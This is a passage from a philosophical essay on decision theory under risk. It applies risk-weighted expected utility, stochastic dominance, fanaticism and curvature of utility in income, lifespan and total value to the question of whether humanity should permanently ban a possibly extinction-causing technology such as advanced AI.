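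This argument applies even to a single choice about a whole civilization. Suppose there is an even chance that an unrelated discovery will soon bring the flourishing future, and that humanity will carry out its decision about the dangerous technology only if the discovery does not happen. By the sure-thing principle, the possible discovery should not affect the decision, but with k = 2 it does. Planning to build is worth 0.8², or 0.64, because the overall chance of extinction is only 20%. Planning a ban is worth 0.5 + 0.5² × 0.5, or 0.625. So someone who would ban the technology if no discovery were possible now plans to build it, although her decision takes effect only if there is no discovery.

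Buchak could reply that the plan to build is less dangerous when there is a good chance that humanity will never have to carry it out. That is true, and a chooser may reasonably care about it. But the reply makes the right policy on a technology depend on how likely it was that the question would never arise, which is uncomfortable.

Another argument treats the value of an option as an estimate of how well it will turn out. Pettigrew defended expected utility in this way before using REU against longtermism. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, illustrates his argument with two bets on a fair coin, one on heads and one on tails, each paying 100 or nothing. A person with k = 2 values each bet at 25, while expected utility values each at 50. If we measure error by the squared distance from the actual payoff, the total error is 6,250 for the estimates of 25 and 5,000 for the estimates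 of 50, whichever way the coin lands. Buchak answers that decision theory ranks means to an end and does not forecast results.

The argument is weaker still for a ban, because nobody can take the opposite bet to building. Valuing the technology at 0.36 instead of 0.6 is less accurate if humanity flourishes and more accurate if it dies out, so neither estimate is better in both cases.

### Plans that a risk-averse person abandons

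In the discovery example, the chooser plans to build if the discovery fails. Once it has failed, she must choose between a 40% chance of extinction and a certain 0.5, and she wants the ban. She no longer wants to follow her plan, even though nothing has surprised her and she has learned nothing new about the technology.

This can leave her worse off for certain. If she foresees the change of mind, she will sacrifice up to 0.015 units in advance to make building automatic, even though she could get the same result without that sacrifice by waiting and then building as planned. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that preferences like hers can lead people to choose a strategy when another available one would be better in every possible state of the world.

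In Briggs's example, Rhoda has k = 2 and prefers the certain million in the first Allais choice. Somebody offers her a small bonus on condition that she first learns whether the ticket is one of the first 89. She foresees that if it isn't, she will prefer the risky option, because a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million will then be worth about 1.65 to her and a certain million will be worth 1. Accepting the bonus therefore means ending up with the risky gamble plus a little extra, which she likes less than the certain million, so she turns down both the bonus and the free information. But she could have taken the bonus and then chosen the million anyway, which would have left her better off whatever the ticket was.

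Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a worse strategy when a better one is available, but she denies that Rhoda does so. Her reason depends on how we picture a person over time. On one picture, Rhoda today can influence Rhoda tomorrow only as she might influence someone else, by offering rewards or removing options. Then the bonus plus the million was never available to her, since she could not choose both at any one moment. Similarly, two people who each do the best they can, given what the other will do, may end up with a result that both dislike, and most theorists do not call either of them irrational. On the other picture, Rhoda is one agent whose acts extend over time. She can then adopt the best plan and stick to it, a policy known as resolute choice, and get both the bonus and the million. Buchak does not decide between these pictures, but she holds that it makes no sense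 to combine the first picture of Rhoda with the options she has only on the second.

Humanity is much more like the first picture, because the people who decide to ban a technology will die, and others will decide whether to keep the ban. Resolute choice requires later generations to follow a plan that they may have good reason to dislike, and nobody can force them to. A risk-averse civilization therefore has an excuse for abandoning its plans, but it still suffers the loss.

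The argument has little force, however, if humanity makes a single decision that settles the matter. *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) helps here. It finds that, under a condition of consistency over time, rules of the same family as REU can depart from expected utility in at most one stage of a decision. A single irreversible choice between building and banning could be that stage. The chooser would then have to be risk-neutral about value at every other stage, including any in which humanity decides whether to keep the ban.

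### Setting the choice among other gambles

The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, applies REU to this case, with k = 2 and every dollar worth the same. The colleague then refuses a single bet, which is worth −$25 to him, but accepts any series of three or more. A hundred bets are worth $4,004.56 to him, not far below the average winnings of $5,000.

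Thoma uses the colleague example against REU, even though REU seems to explain it very well. People face small risks all the time, such as a late train or a bad restaurant, and someone who takes the risky option every time is in effect accepting the long series. If she plans for her life as a whole and sticks to the plan, REU will lead her to treat each small gamble almost exactly as a risk-neutral person would. If she may instead consider each gamble on its own, the same attitude to risk can justify nearly any pattern of choices, depending on how many gambles she considers at once. Thoma concludes that REU either gives much the same guidance as expected utility in such cases or gives very little at all.

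Thoma and Weisberg had already raised a related problem about the Allais choices. A person who wins a million dollars may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit, so her certain million is a gamble over ways her life could go. REU has to include this uncertainty, because treating several outcomes as one changes the result. Thoma and Weisberg gave each prize a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 0.2, where 1 is the value of gaining a million. At k = 2, the value of the safe option in the first choice fell to about 0.887 and that of the risky one to about 0.900, so REU favored the risky option in both choices, as expected utility does. They tried values of k from 1 to 10 and found none that restored the popular pattern.

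Buchak replies that the bell shape is wrong because a million dollars mainly protects people from the worst outcomes. A value of k = 2 fits the popular choices again if the spread for the million has a long tail only on the bad side, the spread for no prize has a long tail only on the good side, and $5 million is only about 1.3 times as valuable as $1 million. She also thinks that people asked about the Allais choices take the million at face value, as a thought experiment invites them to. Their reasoning would then be sound for the choice they have in mind, even if a real million is riskier.

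This averaging has little relevance to a choice about a whole civilization, because an extinct civilization cannot make up for its loss with later wins the way Samuelson's colleague could. Thoma claims only that risk aversion fades when the stakes are small.

The earlier example, with a 40% chance of extinction and a ban worth 0.5, can be extended by adding an unrelated, bell-shaped uncertainty about total value that is the same whichever option humanity chooses. At k = 2, the ban remains the better option until the standard deviation of this uncertainty reaches about 0.6, which is 60% of the difference in value between extinction and the flourishing future. Nothing in a person's ordinary life, or in the ordinary affairs of nations, is uncertain on that scale. But a person who cares about everything of value in the universe may face much more uncertainty than this.

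### Background uncertainty and stochastic dominance

The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses that kind of uncertainty to argue that people with very different attitudes to risk should often make the same choice. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. For example, a 60% chance of a prize dominates a 50% chance of the same prize. Expected utility and REU both favor the dominant option whatever the value of k, as long as r rises throughout, and a rule that doesn't favor the dominant option is very hard to defend.

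Consider an even chance of gaining 2 units of value or losing 1. On its own, this gamble does not dominate doing nothing, because only the gamble can leave the chooser below 0. Now suppose the rest of the world contains an unknown whole number of units of value, and the probability falls by a fifth with each unit away from the most likely number. The chooser's gain or loss will be added to that amount.

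For any target total, the gamble makes her miss the target if the rest of the world reaches it exactly and she loses. It makes her reach the target if the rest of the world falls short by 1 or 2 and she wins. Falling short by 1 is at least 0.8 times as likely as hitting the target exactly, and falling short by 2 at least 0.64 times as likely, so together they are at least 1.44 times as likely. The gamble therefore raises her chance of reaching any given target. This means it dominates doing nothing, and even an extremely risk-averse person should accept it. Something similar holds for any gamble with limited stakes and a positive expected gain, if the background uncertainty is of the right kind and large enough.

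Tarsney holds that anyone who judges options partly by the total value in the world cannot avoid this sort of uncertainty, because they do not know how much happiness and suffering there has been or how many other planets have life. He concludes that many options with higher expected value are also stochastically dominant for them.

If building carries a 40% chance of extinction, it dominates the ban when the background uncertainty falls off steadily on both sides, as in the example, and has a standard deviation at least about 1.7 times the distance between extinction and the flourishing future. This assumes that the amounts can vary continuously. A person who accepts that much uncertainty should build, whatever her value of k.

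The uncertainty must be larger than the value of humanity's entire future, and it must concern things that do not depend on whether humanity survives. Someone who considers only humanity's future has no such background uncertainty, because extinction settles how that future goes. Strict dominance also fails if very low totals become improbable too quickly, as they do under a bell curve, because the gamble then always leaves a slightly higher chance of the very worst totals. A moderately risk-averse person would still build the technology if the bell curve were wide enough, as the calculation at k = 2 shows, but an extremely risk-averse person might not.

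It is also odd for whether to ban a machine on Earth to depend on life on distant planets. A risk-neutral person can ignore that life, because value elsewhere adds the same amount to every option. For a person who uses REU, it can reverse the choice, so she has to form a view about it. This is an advantage of neutrality even if the uncertainty about value elsewhere is too small to produce dominance.

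### Similar choices elsewhere

The universe might contain other civilizations that face the same choice. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that this possibility makes it almost impossible for anyone who accepts evidential decision theory to be risk averse about total value. On that theory, a person should choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed, even if the act does not cause the good results. For instance, her decision to vote is some evidence that people who think like her will vote too.

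If humanity decides to build, that is likewise evidence that similar civilizations, reasoning in similar ways, build too. The choice is then evidence about a long series of gambles, and good and bad results average out as they did for Samuelson's colleague. In the running example with k = 2, eight civilizations making the same choice are enough to favor building. If each faces an independent 40% chance of extinction, building is worth about 0.504 for each of them, slightly more than the ban. With thousands of civilizations, it is worth nearly its expected value of 0.6 for each.

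Unlike the argument from life's other gambles, this one applies even to a choice that humanity makes only once. But it depends on several assumptions. People who accept causal decision theory, on which only an act's effects count, can disregard the other civilizations. So can people who think that a government deciding about Earth should consider only Earth.

Even for an evidential theorist, the risk averages out only if the civilizations' results are independent. A 40% chance of extinction may mean that each civilization's survival is a separate matter of chance, or that we don't know whether any civilization can control the technology. In the second case they all survive or all die, so the risk doesn't average out however many there are, and at k = 2 building is still worth 0.36 for each.

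A mixture of shared and independent risk can also favor the ban. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology kills every civilization that builds it, and that otherwise each civilization has its own 25% chance of dying. The overall chance of extinction is still 40%. With an unlimited number of civilizations, building is worth 0.8² × 0.75, or 0.48, which is less than the ban's 0.5. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence seems to be about whether anyone can control it, rather than about luck, and Wilkinson's argument is weakest for that kind of uncertainty.

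### The price of neutrality

A person who accepts risk neutrality has to accept it even when the numbers are extreme. If a restrained civilization is worth one millionth of a flourishing one, she should build a technology as long as its chance of killing everyone is below 99.9999%. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if any chance of a good, however small, beats any certain good, however great, provided the uncertain good is large enough. In an example from Rethink Priorities, saving ten people with 99% certainty has an expected value of 9.9 lives, while a 1-in-100-billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people has an expected value of 12. A risk-neutral person prefers the second option, though she will almost certainly save nobody.

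Defenders of neutrality can reply that the gamble seems horrifying because g is too low. Most people who are horrified by accepting a 99.9999% chance of extinction do not believe that billions of people living decent lives for a very long time are worth only a millionth as much as the future the technology could bring. If they would refuse to build at any chance of extinction above 99%, then by the risk-neutral rule they value the restrained civilization at 0.01 or more. This reply works for people who are open to revising their values, but a total utilitarian who reaches a tiny g by counting future lives cannot revise it just because she dislikes the result.

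REU does not avoid fanaticism. Because r gives some weight to every probability above zero, a large enough prize can still outweigh any certain good. At k = 2, the person choosing whom to save would give up the ten only if about 10^23 lives were at stake, instead of about 10^12. She would still build at a 99.8% chance of extinction when g is one in a million.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any way of avoiding fanaticism, including ignoring probabilities below some threshold, has an awkward consequence. Suppose someone is sure to receive some good and is offered ten times as much in return for cutting its probability by 1%. Almost everyone would accept this trade and the next one like it. After a thousand trades, the sure good has become a 1-in-23,000 chance of something unimaginably large, and further trades can make the chance as small as one likes. A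 person who refuses the final gamble must either turn down one of these very attractive trades or prefer each step to the one before without preferring the last to the first.

The answer also depends on where the threshold is set. If people ignored any outcome less likely than one in a million, Pettigrew's model would lose its long miserable future, at 1 in 10 million, but keep its long happy one, at 1 in 100,000. The case against preventing extinction would then disappear.

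Fanaticism can also favor a ban. Suppose that building a technology is almost sure to bring a flourishing future, but carries a one-in-a-billion chance of a future a trillion times as bad as the flourishing one is good. If the flourishing future has a value of 1, building has an expected value of about −999, so a risk-neutral person would give the technology up. Anyone who objects to risking humanity's future for a tiny chance of an enormous good should find it equally strange to give up a flourishing future to avoid a tiny chance of an enormous harm.

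Tarsney suggests that rationality requires us to choose the stochastically dominant option when there is one, but does not require us to maximize expected value beyond that. Background uncertainty makes ordinary good bets dominant, but not bets that depend on extremely small chances of extreme payoffs, so a person could follow expected value in most choices and still refuse those bets. This gives only limited support to a ban, however. When g is one in a million and the chance of extinction is 99.99%, building already dominates if the background has a standard deviation of about 1.4% of the flourishing future's value. Total utilitarians, whose way of counting value made g so small, are also the people most likely to be that uncertain about value elsewhere.

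Neutrality may face a more basic problem, because the future might have no expected value at all. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, illustrates this with the Pasadena game. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the payoff is 2 if that happens on the first toss, −2 on the second, 8/3 on the third, and so on, with ever larger gains and losses. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, and reordering the terms can make it add up to any number. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the total value of the future plausibly supports a distribution with the same defect. Expected value would then not rank any two options, including building and banning.

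Risk sensitivity is one way to avoid this, because the right pattern of weights can limit the influence of the extreme payoffs. Wilkinson considers this solution but does not adopt it, and shows that a strong enough extension of expected value theory can rank such options while remaining risk-neutral. The problem arises only if there is no limit to how good or bad the future can be. It does not occur on the scale from 0 to 1, but putting every possible future on that scale assumes that value has a limit.

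## Averse to risk in what: income, years of life, total value or one's own impact

Many economists assume there is a limit to how much good money can do for one person. Anyone who accepts that limit and thinks mainly about income should refuse even modest risks of extinction, however much wealth a technology could bring. Someone who thinks about years of life may accept an extinction risk of more than 90%. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about a permanent ban because they are cautious about different things.

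### Income

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of running it raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. When the society switches the AI off, consumption stays at the level it has reached. Never switching it on is a permanent ban. Jones says his figures for the yearly risk are "completely made up", so his results are useful for showing how the answer changes with the assumptions.

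Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if the extra consumption is worth more than the extra chance of death. Jones uses a typical American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that is as bad as losing 6% of their consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain, so people should switch the AI on. As they get richer, each extra dollar does less for them, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should switch the AI off when it is worth ten.

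How soon that happens depends on the curvature of the value of income.

| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With a curvature of 1, the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before the society switches the AI off. With a curvature of 2, it rises almost in proportion to consumption, and the society switches the AI off after consumption has grown by 57%. If extra income stayed equally valuable as people got richer, the society would never switch the AI off, even though it would almost certainly die out.

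The results are just as sensitive to the danger. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption while the gain is still 10%, so a society with any of these curvatures should never start. Poorer people should accept more danger. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times her consumption, and she would run even the AI with the 2% risk until her consumption reached about 86% of the American average.

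#### Why curvature above 1 puts a ceiling on value

Jones also considers a one-off risk, which is closer to the simple model of the ban. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. With AI, everyone may die at once, but if they survive, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the break-even probability in each case.

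| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds very little value at a curvature of 2 or 3. If death has a value of 0 and the curvature is 2, a year at today's American consumption is worth 6 units and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7, because each doubling of consumption adds half as much as the one before. A person should therefore accept at most a one in seven (14%) chance of death to move from 6 to 7. The break-even risk is only half of that because consumption would grow by 2% a year without AI, which would bring people closer to 7 anyway. If a ban stopped all growth, they should accept up to the full 14%.

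At a curvature of 1, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses a curvature above 1.

#### Where life stops being worth living

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a planner acting for everyone should accept from AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without such AI. If it grows by 30% a year after a successful transition, and welfare is discounted at 3% a year, the planner should accept any risk short of certainty at a curvature of 0.7, up to 45% at 1, up to 0.28% at 1.5, and up to about 1 in 87,000 at 2. (The paper's text gives 0.0028% for a curvature of 1.5, but its table gives 0.28%.)

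The last figure is thousands of times smaller than Jones's 7.1%, although the curvature is the same and the reward is similar. Most of the difference comes from the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. In Jones's model with a curvature of 2, that threshold is one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less and want to go on living. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply a threshold of about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, or roughly a dollar a year. Life today is then within 0.002% of the ceiling, so more wealth can hardly improve it. If the threshold were one fiftieth of today's consumption, the planner would accept a risk of about 1% at a curvature of 2 and about 9% at 1.5.

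A ceiling on the well-being that people can get from income guarantees that they should refuse to take large risks for more income only if they are already close to that ceiling, and nobody has measured how close they are.

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only after a delay. With a curvature of 1.5, the planner should accept this AI if extinction is at least 196 years away. With a curvature of 1, 42 years is enough. These results depend heavily on discounting, since at 3% a year everything after 196 years gets only about 0.3% of the total weight. A planner who did not discount would never accept certain extinction in exchange for growth.

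#### Longer lives as compensation

In Jones's model, people accept much more risk if AI also cuts the death rate. When the curvature of utility is 2, the highest extinction risk they would accept rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". Extra years of life keep adding value, whereas the value of extra income approaches a limit.

This assumes that a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because both give each person a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree and would accept less risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a possible reason. People who care about their descendants can partly protect themselves against their own deaths by having children, but nothing protects a family against extinction. If a family line stays the same size,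 only the risk of extinction matters in the calculation, not individual deaths. Halving the death rate would then do little to compensate for a risk of extinction, unless it also made the population larger.

They also find that a greater danger of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. Suppose other dangers give humanity a 1% chance of extinction each year, so it can expect to last about another hundred years. Averting a one-off 10% risk then saves about ten years on average. If the other dangers carry only a 0.1% chance each year, averting the same risk saves about a hundred years. But the same dangers would also cut short a flourishing future unless the technology reduced them, so this doesn't by itself favor building it.

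Population size matters a great deal in Jones's last set of results. If people give future generations nearly full weight and the death rate halves, the break-even for infinite consumption is above 90% even at a curvature of 3. Because he keeps the birth rate fixed, the lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, which makes the value of the future enormous. The ceiling limits how good one person's year can be, but not how many people there are. If a flourishing future had a thousand times as many people as a restrained civilization, g would be below 0.001 even if everyone in both were rich.

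### Years of life

Bostrom counts only people alive today, in the model behind his comparison with risky surgery. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence beats never launching it if

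(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds when p is below about 97%. In the simple model this means a g of 40/1,400, or about 0.029.

Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom takes this as a sign that years of life have diminishing value. Studies in health economics suggest that their value rises with the number of years raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom's main estimate is 0.74, which means a curvature of 0.26. Someone with that curvature values the coin flip about 84% as much as the life she has left, so she refuses it. She would need a 60% chance of winning to accept.

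That much risk aversion hardly changes the result for the choice between launching and never launching:

p* = 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74, or about 93%

The break-even is 95% at one end of the range of estimates and 90% at the other. Bostrom's own results with a curvature of 0.26 are about when to launch, and there too he finds that people with that curvature should accept only somewhat less risk than risk-neutral people.

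Other assumptions matter more. Bostrom's formulas give these break-even probabilities:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | No curvature | Curvature 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 93% |
| 1,400 years, with a discount rate of 3% a year | 44% | 35% |
| 60 years | 33% | 26% |

At a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years and one of 1,400 years only about 33. Someone who discounts the future at this rate should reject some risks that a patient person would take, even if neither is averse to risk. If the technology raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, neither should accept more than a one-in-three chance of death.

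The value of extra years of life may also have a ceiling. Bostrom discusses the view that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. People who expect to reach 70 anyway would then have no reason to risk their lives for more years, though they might still do so for better ones. He suspects this view comes from the illness and loneliness of old age today, which a superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to live, but it doesn't show whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the fiftieth.

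The model leaves out future generations, so anyone who thinks the end of humanity would be a loss beyond the deaths of everyone now alive should not use a break-even of 93% or 97% to decide what to accept.

### Total value

Let g now be the share of a flourishing future's total welfare that a restrained civilization would have, and suppose that value rises with total welfare raised to a power a, between 0 and 1. Building is worth 1 − p and the ban is worth g^a, so

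p* = 1 − g^a

Under risk-weighted expected utility (REU), the break-even was 1 − g^(1/k). This equals the break-even for a person who values total welfare raised to the power a if k = 1/a. For example, when g is 0.01, a person who values the square root of total welfare and a person with a k of 2 both have a break-even of 90%. Bostrom's power of 0.74 corresponds to a k of about 1.35, and the most cautious k that Buchak thinks reasonable, 2.585, corresponds to a power of about 0.39. No k, however high, corresponds to a curvature of 1 or more, which economists commonly use for income.

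The two attitudes lead to the same choices when the options are a sure thing and a gamble that ends in either extinction or a flourishing future, but they can differ if the gamble could also end in a long, miserable future.

#### A third outcome

Suppose that building has a 50% chance of bringing the flourishing future, a 40% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a long miserable future worth −1. With k = 2, the REU of building is

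−1 + 0.9² × 1 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.06

The other person takes the square root of welfare. If we assume she treats bad futures the same way as good ones, misery still counts as −1. Building is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to her, the same as a guaranteed welfare of 0.16, whose square root is 0.4. If a restrained civilization has a tenth of the welfare of a flourishing one, she wants to build, while the person with a k of 2 wants the ban.

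They disagree because REU raises the weight on the miserable future from 10% to 19%, while diminishing value leaves it at 10%. The second person could reach the same verdict as the first by counting misery as about −2.55 instead of −1. But if the chance of misery were 1% and that of extinction 49%, she would have to count it as about −2.03, so no single value would make her agree with REU every time.

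The difference is much greater with Pettigrew's figures for the four futures. Taking square roots shrinks the long happy future and the long miserable one equally, so the happy one still contributes a hundred times as much as the miserable one subtracts. Survival therefore remains better than extinction, whereas at k = 2 extinction is better. Pettigrew's argument doesn't apply to a person whose risk aversion comes only from this kind of diminishing value. It would apply if each further unit of misery counted for more than the one before, since a vast miserable future would then be worse than an equally vast happy one is good.

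#### Welfare that already exists

Diminishing value also makes a person's choice depend on how much welfare there is elsewhere. Suppose value rises with the square root of all the welfare in the universe, past and present, and the rest of the universe contains ten times as much as humanity's flourishing future would. The break-even at g = 0.01 is then about 99%, compared with 90% if there is nothing else, because humanity's future is a small addition to a large total and each unit of welfare in it adds almost the same value. A known amount of welfare elsewhere doesn't affect choices under REU, because it adds the same amount to every outcome. Anyone who justifies caution about humanity's future by diminishing value therefore has to explain why she counts only humanity's future.

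In return, she avoids the objections to REU that rest on the sure-thing principle, because she still maximizes expected utility.

#### A ceiling on total value

If total value has a ceiling and a restrained civilization reaches 90% of it, g is at least 0.9 and the break-even risk falls to at most 10%, however many trillions of people a flourishing future contains. On this view, a risk-neutral person should refuse the 98% or 99% risks that total utilitarians seem committed to accepting. Someone with a k of 2 who accepts the same ceiling should refuse any risk above about 5%.

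The ceiling favors a ban only if the restrained civilization gets close enough to it. If the ceiling is ten times higher, so that the restrained civilization reaches only 9% of it and the flourishing future still comes close to 100%, the break-even risk is about 91%. Supporters of a ban therefore need a reason to think that the ceiling is low. For income, the reason is that a person can use only so much, but that doesn't obviously apply to the number of good lives. A low ceiling would also mean that, once a few billion people were living well, saving another planet full of happy people would hardly matter.

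Anyone who sets an upper limit on how good a future can be must also decide whether to set a lower limit on how bad it can be. Without a lower limit, a tiny chance of a sufficiently large miserable future can outweigh everything else, because the upper limit prevents any good future from balancing it. With a lower limit, two futures full of misery may count as almost equally bad even if one has a million times as many victims. Both implications are hard to accept, and which one a person accepts could determine whether she wants a ban.

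### One's own impact

Difference-making risk aversion, the dislike of achieving nothing or doing harm, often favors the opposite choice from caution about how the world turns out. Rethink Priorities compared the two attitudes in a 2023 study of where to give money, which included two imaginary projects for reducing the risk of existential catastrophe. The "risky" project has a larger expected effect than the "conservative" one, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. The table shows projects whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. Each score is roughly the number of zeros in the good done per $1,000, so 5 means at least 100,000 units, and a negative score means that giving is worse than doing nothing. Scores are comparable only within a column.

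| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to bad states of the world | Averse to making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5 | 4 | −5 |
| Conservative | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column applies moderate REU to how the world turns out. The last column applies the same kind of weighting, also at a moderate level, to the difference the donation makes. Both projects go from far better than bed nets to worse than doing nothing.

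Very little risk aversion is needed to reject the catastrophe projects that Rethink Priorities modelled. A risk-neutral person would give up saving ten people for certain if she had more than a 1% chance of saving a thousand. Rethink Priorities finds that someone who would require at least a 3% chance should not give to any of them. With the risk function x^k, requiring 3% corresponds to a k of about 1.3, compared with 1 for a risk-neutral person.

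The study acknowledges that its inputs are largely guesses. Its model also omits long, miserable futures, and leaving them out makes preventing extinction look better in the middle column. Another result depends less on that omission. A donor who cares about lowering the probability of catastrophe, not only about personally averting one, can be quite averse to unknown probabilities and still support the conservative project, which keeps its score of 4.

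St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, reports that Greaves and her co-authors object to aversion to risk in one's own impact as partly egoistic and not very impartial. It seems strange for someone who wants to help others to prefer a worse prospect for them because it gives her a better chance of being the one who helped. This objection is strong against a donor who claims to care only about the good of the world. It is weaker against someone who wants her life's work to achieve something, but that wish is a poor guide to what humanity should do.

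#### What counts as making no difference

St Jules adds that aversion to making a bad difference depends on choosing one option as the default and measuring every other option against it. In one example, the probability of a tornado is 50% whether one acts or does nothing, but acting leads to a tornado in exactly the cases where doing nothing does not. If doing nothing is the default, someone with this aversion still prefers to do nothing, because acting might cause a tornado that would not otherwise have happened.

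A choice between building and banning has no obvious default. Suppose g is 0.5 and a person applies REU, with k = 2, to the difference she makes. If the technology will be built unless she acts, a ban gains 0.5 when the technology would have been fatal and loses 0.5 when it would have been safe. She supports the ban only if the chance of extinction is above about 71%. If nobody will build it unless she acts, building gains 0.5 when the technology is safe and loses 0.5 when it is fatal, so she builds only if the chance of extinction is below about 29%. Between 29% and 71%, she prefers whatever would happen without her.

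The lower figure equals her break-even under ordinary REU because, when the ban has a certain result, aversion to a bad world gives the same answer as aversion to making things worse than they would be under a ban. The usual argument that risk aversion favors a ban therefore also applies to someone averse to making a bad difference, but only if she treats a world without the technology as the starting point. That seems natural for a machine nobody has begun to design, and much less natural for advanced AI, which many companies are already trying to build. She could support a ban on the first and oppose a ban on the second, even if she thought them equally dangerous and equally promising.

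Someone who campaigns for a ban faces the same difficulty. St Jules points out that persuading other people to abandon a risky project can itself be risky, because the persuader is responsible for the loss of the good the project might have done. If the technology has a 10% chance of causing extinction, a successful campaign for a permanent ban has a 90% chance of depriving humanity of a flourishing future. A campaigner who hates having done harm has to weigh that against the 10% chance that she saved everyone.

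One of St Jules's suggested repairs is to take the value of the ban relative to building and subtract the value of building relative to the ban. With k = 2, a person who does this prefers the ban exactly when p is above 1 − g, the risk-neutral break-even point. Because neither option now counts as the default, her aversion no longer gives her a reason to favor or oppose the ban.

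## Whose attitude to risk should count

A permanent ban binds everyone, including people not yet born, so it matters whose attitude to risk goes into the calculation. Suppose that a restrained civilization is worth half as much as a flourishing one (g = 0.5) and that building the technology has a 40% chance of causing extinction. A risk-neutral president would build it, and a risk-averse president with k = 2 would ban it. If leaders may use their own attitudes, the decision could depend on who won the last election, even if the candidates agreed about every fact and value.

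One version of Pettigrew's argument lets each person apply her own attitude to risk, k, to the good of the world, as she does to her own life. In a stronger version, Pettigrew follows Buchak, who thinks a person choosing for others should defer to the risk attitudes of the people she affects.

### The most cautious reasonable attitude

Buchak begins with choosing for one other person. If the chooser knows that person's attitude to risk, she should use it. If she doesn't, she should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that a reasonable person could have, so that nobody can fairly complain afterwards that she gave too little weight to the bad outcome. Buchak calls this the Risk Principle, and she used it in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) to argue that the interests of worse-off people matter more.

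She thinks tastes differ from attitudes to risk. Someone buying ice cream for a friend can pick chocolate on the slightest evidence that the friend prefers it, because no flavor is the default. When someone chooses a risk for another person, caution is the default, and the chooser needs a good reason to depart from it.

It is odd that people can complain if we take too much risk for them but not if we take too little. Buchak admits that she can't explain this, but she thinks it fits how we behave. Suppose the driver of a carpool discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she doesn't need it to arrive late because she was fixing the belts, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to ride without them. The example is persuasive partly because the passengers lose only a little time. They would have a complaint too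 if the driver's caution meant that they could never travel again, and a permanent ban on a technology may be closer to that case.

Buchak speculates that the limit of reasonable caution is a k of about 2.585, which gives the worse half of the outcomes five times the weight of the better half. She notes that this roughly matches a 1993 study by Erik Nord, in which people gave about five times as much weight to the worse-off half of individuals in a hypothetical choice about medical outcomes. But that study concerned fairness between people, not risk.

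#### Choosing for future people

We don't know the risk attitudes of people who don't exist yet, so Buchak derives a Future Risk-Avoidance Principle, which holds that a decision whose largest effects fall on a large group of future people should be very risk-avoidant. In her climate example, six degrees of warming is only a tenth as bad for people alive now as for future people. The table shows the value of each policy to each group, calculated from her figures.

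| Group and policy | Risk-neutral | k = 2.585 |
|---|---|---|
| Present people, unlimited emissions | 425 | 314 |
| Present people, precaution | −10 | −26 |
| Future people, unlimited emissions | −25 | −804 |
| Future people, precaution | −100 | −256 |

Present people prefer unlimited emissions even at the limit of reasonable caution, while future people prefer precaution once their risk aversion, k, is above about 1.2. Buchak argues that future people's preferences should count at least equally, because future people are at least as numerous as present people and have more at stake. She doesn't claim that the most cautious group should always have a veto. If the groups are the same size and everyone has a k of 2.585, precaution leaves each present person about 339 units worse off and each future person about 547 units better off.

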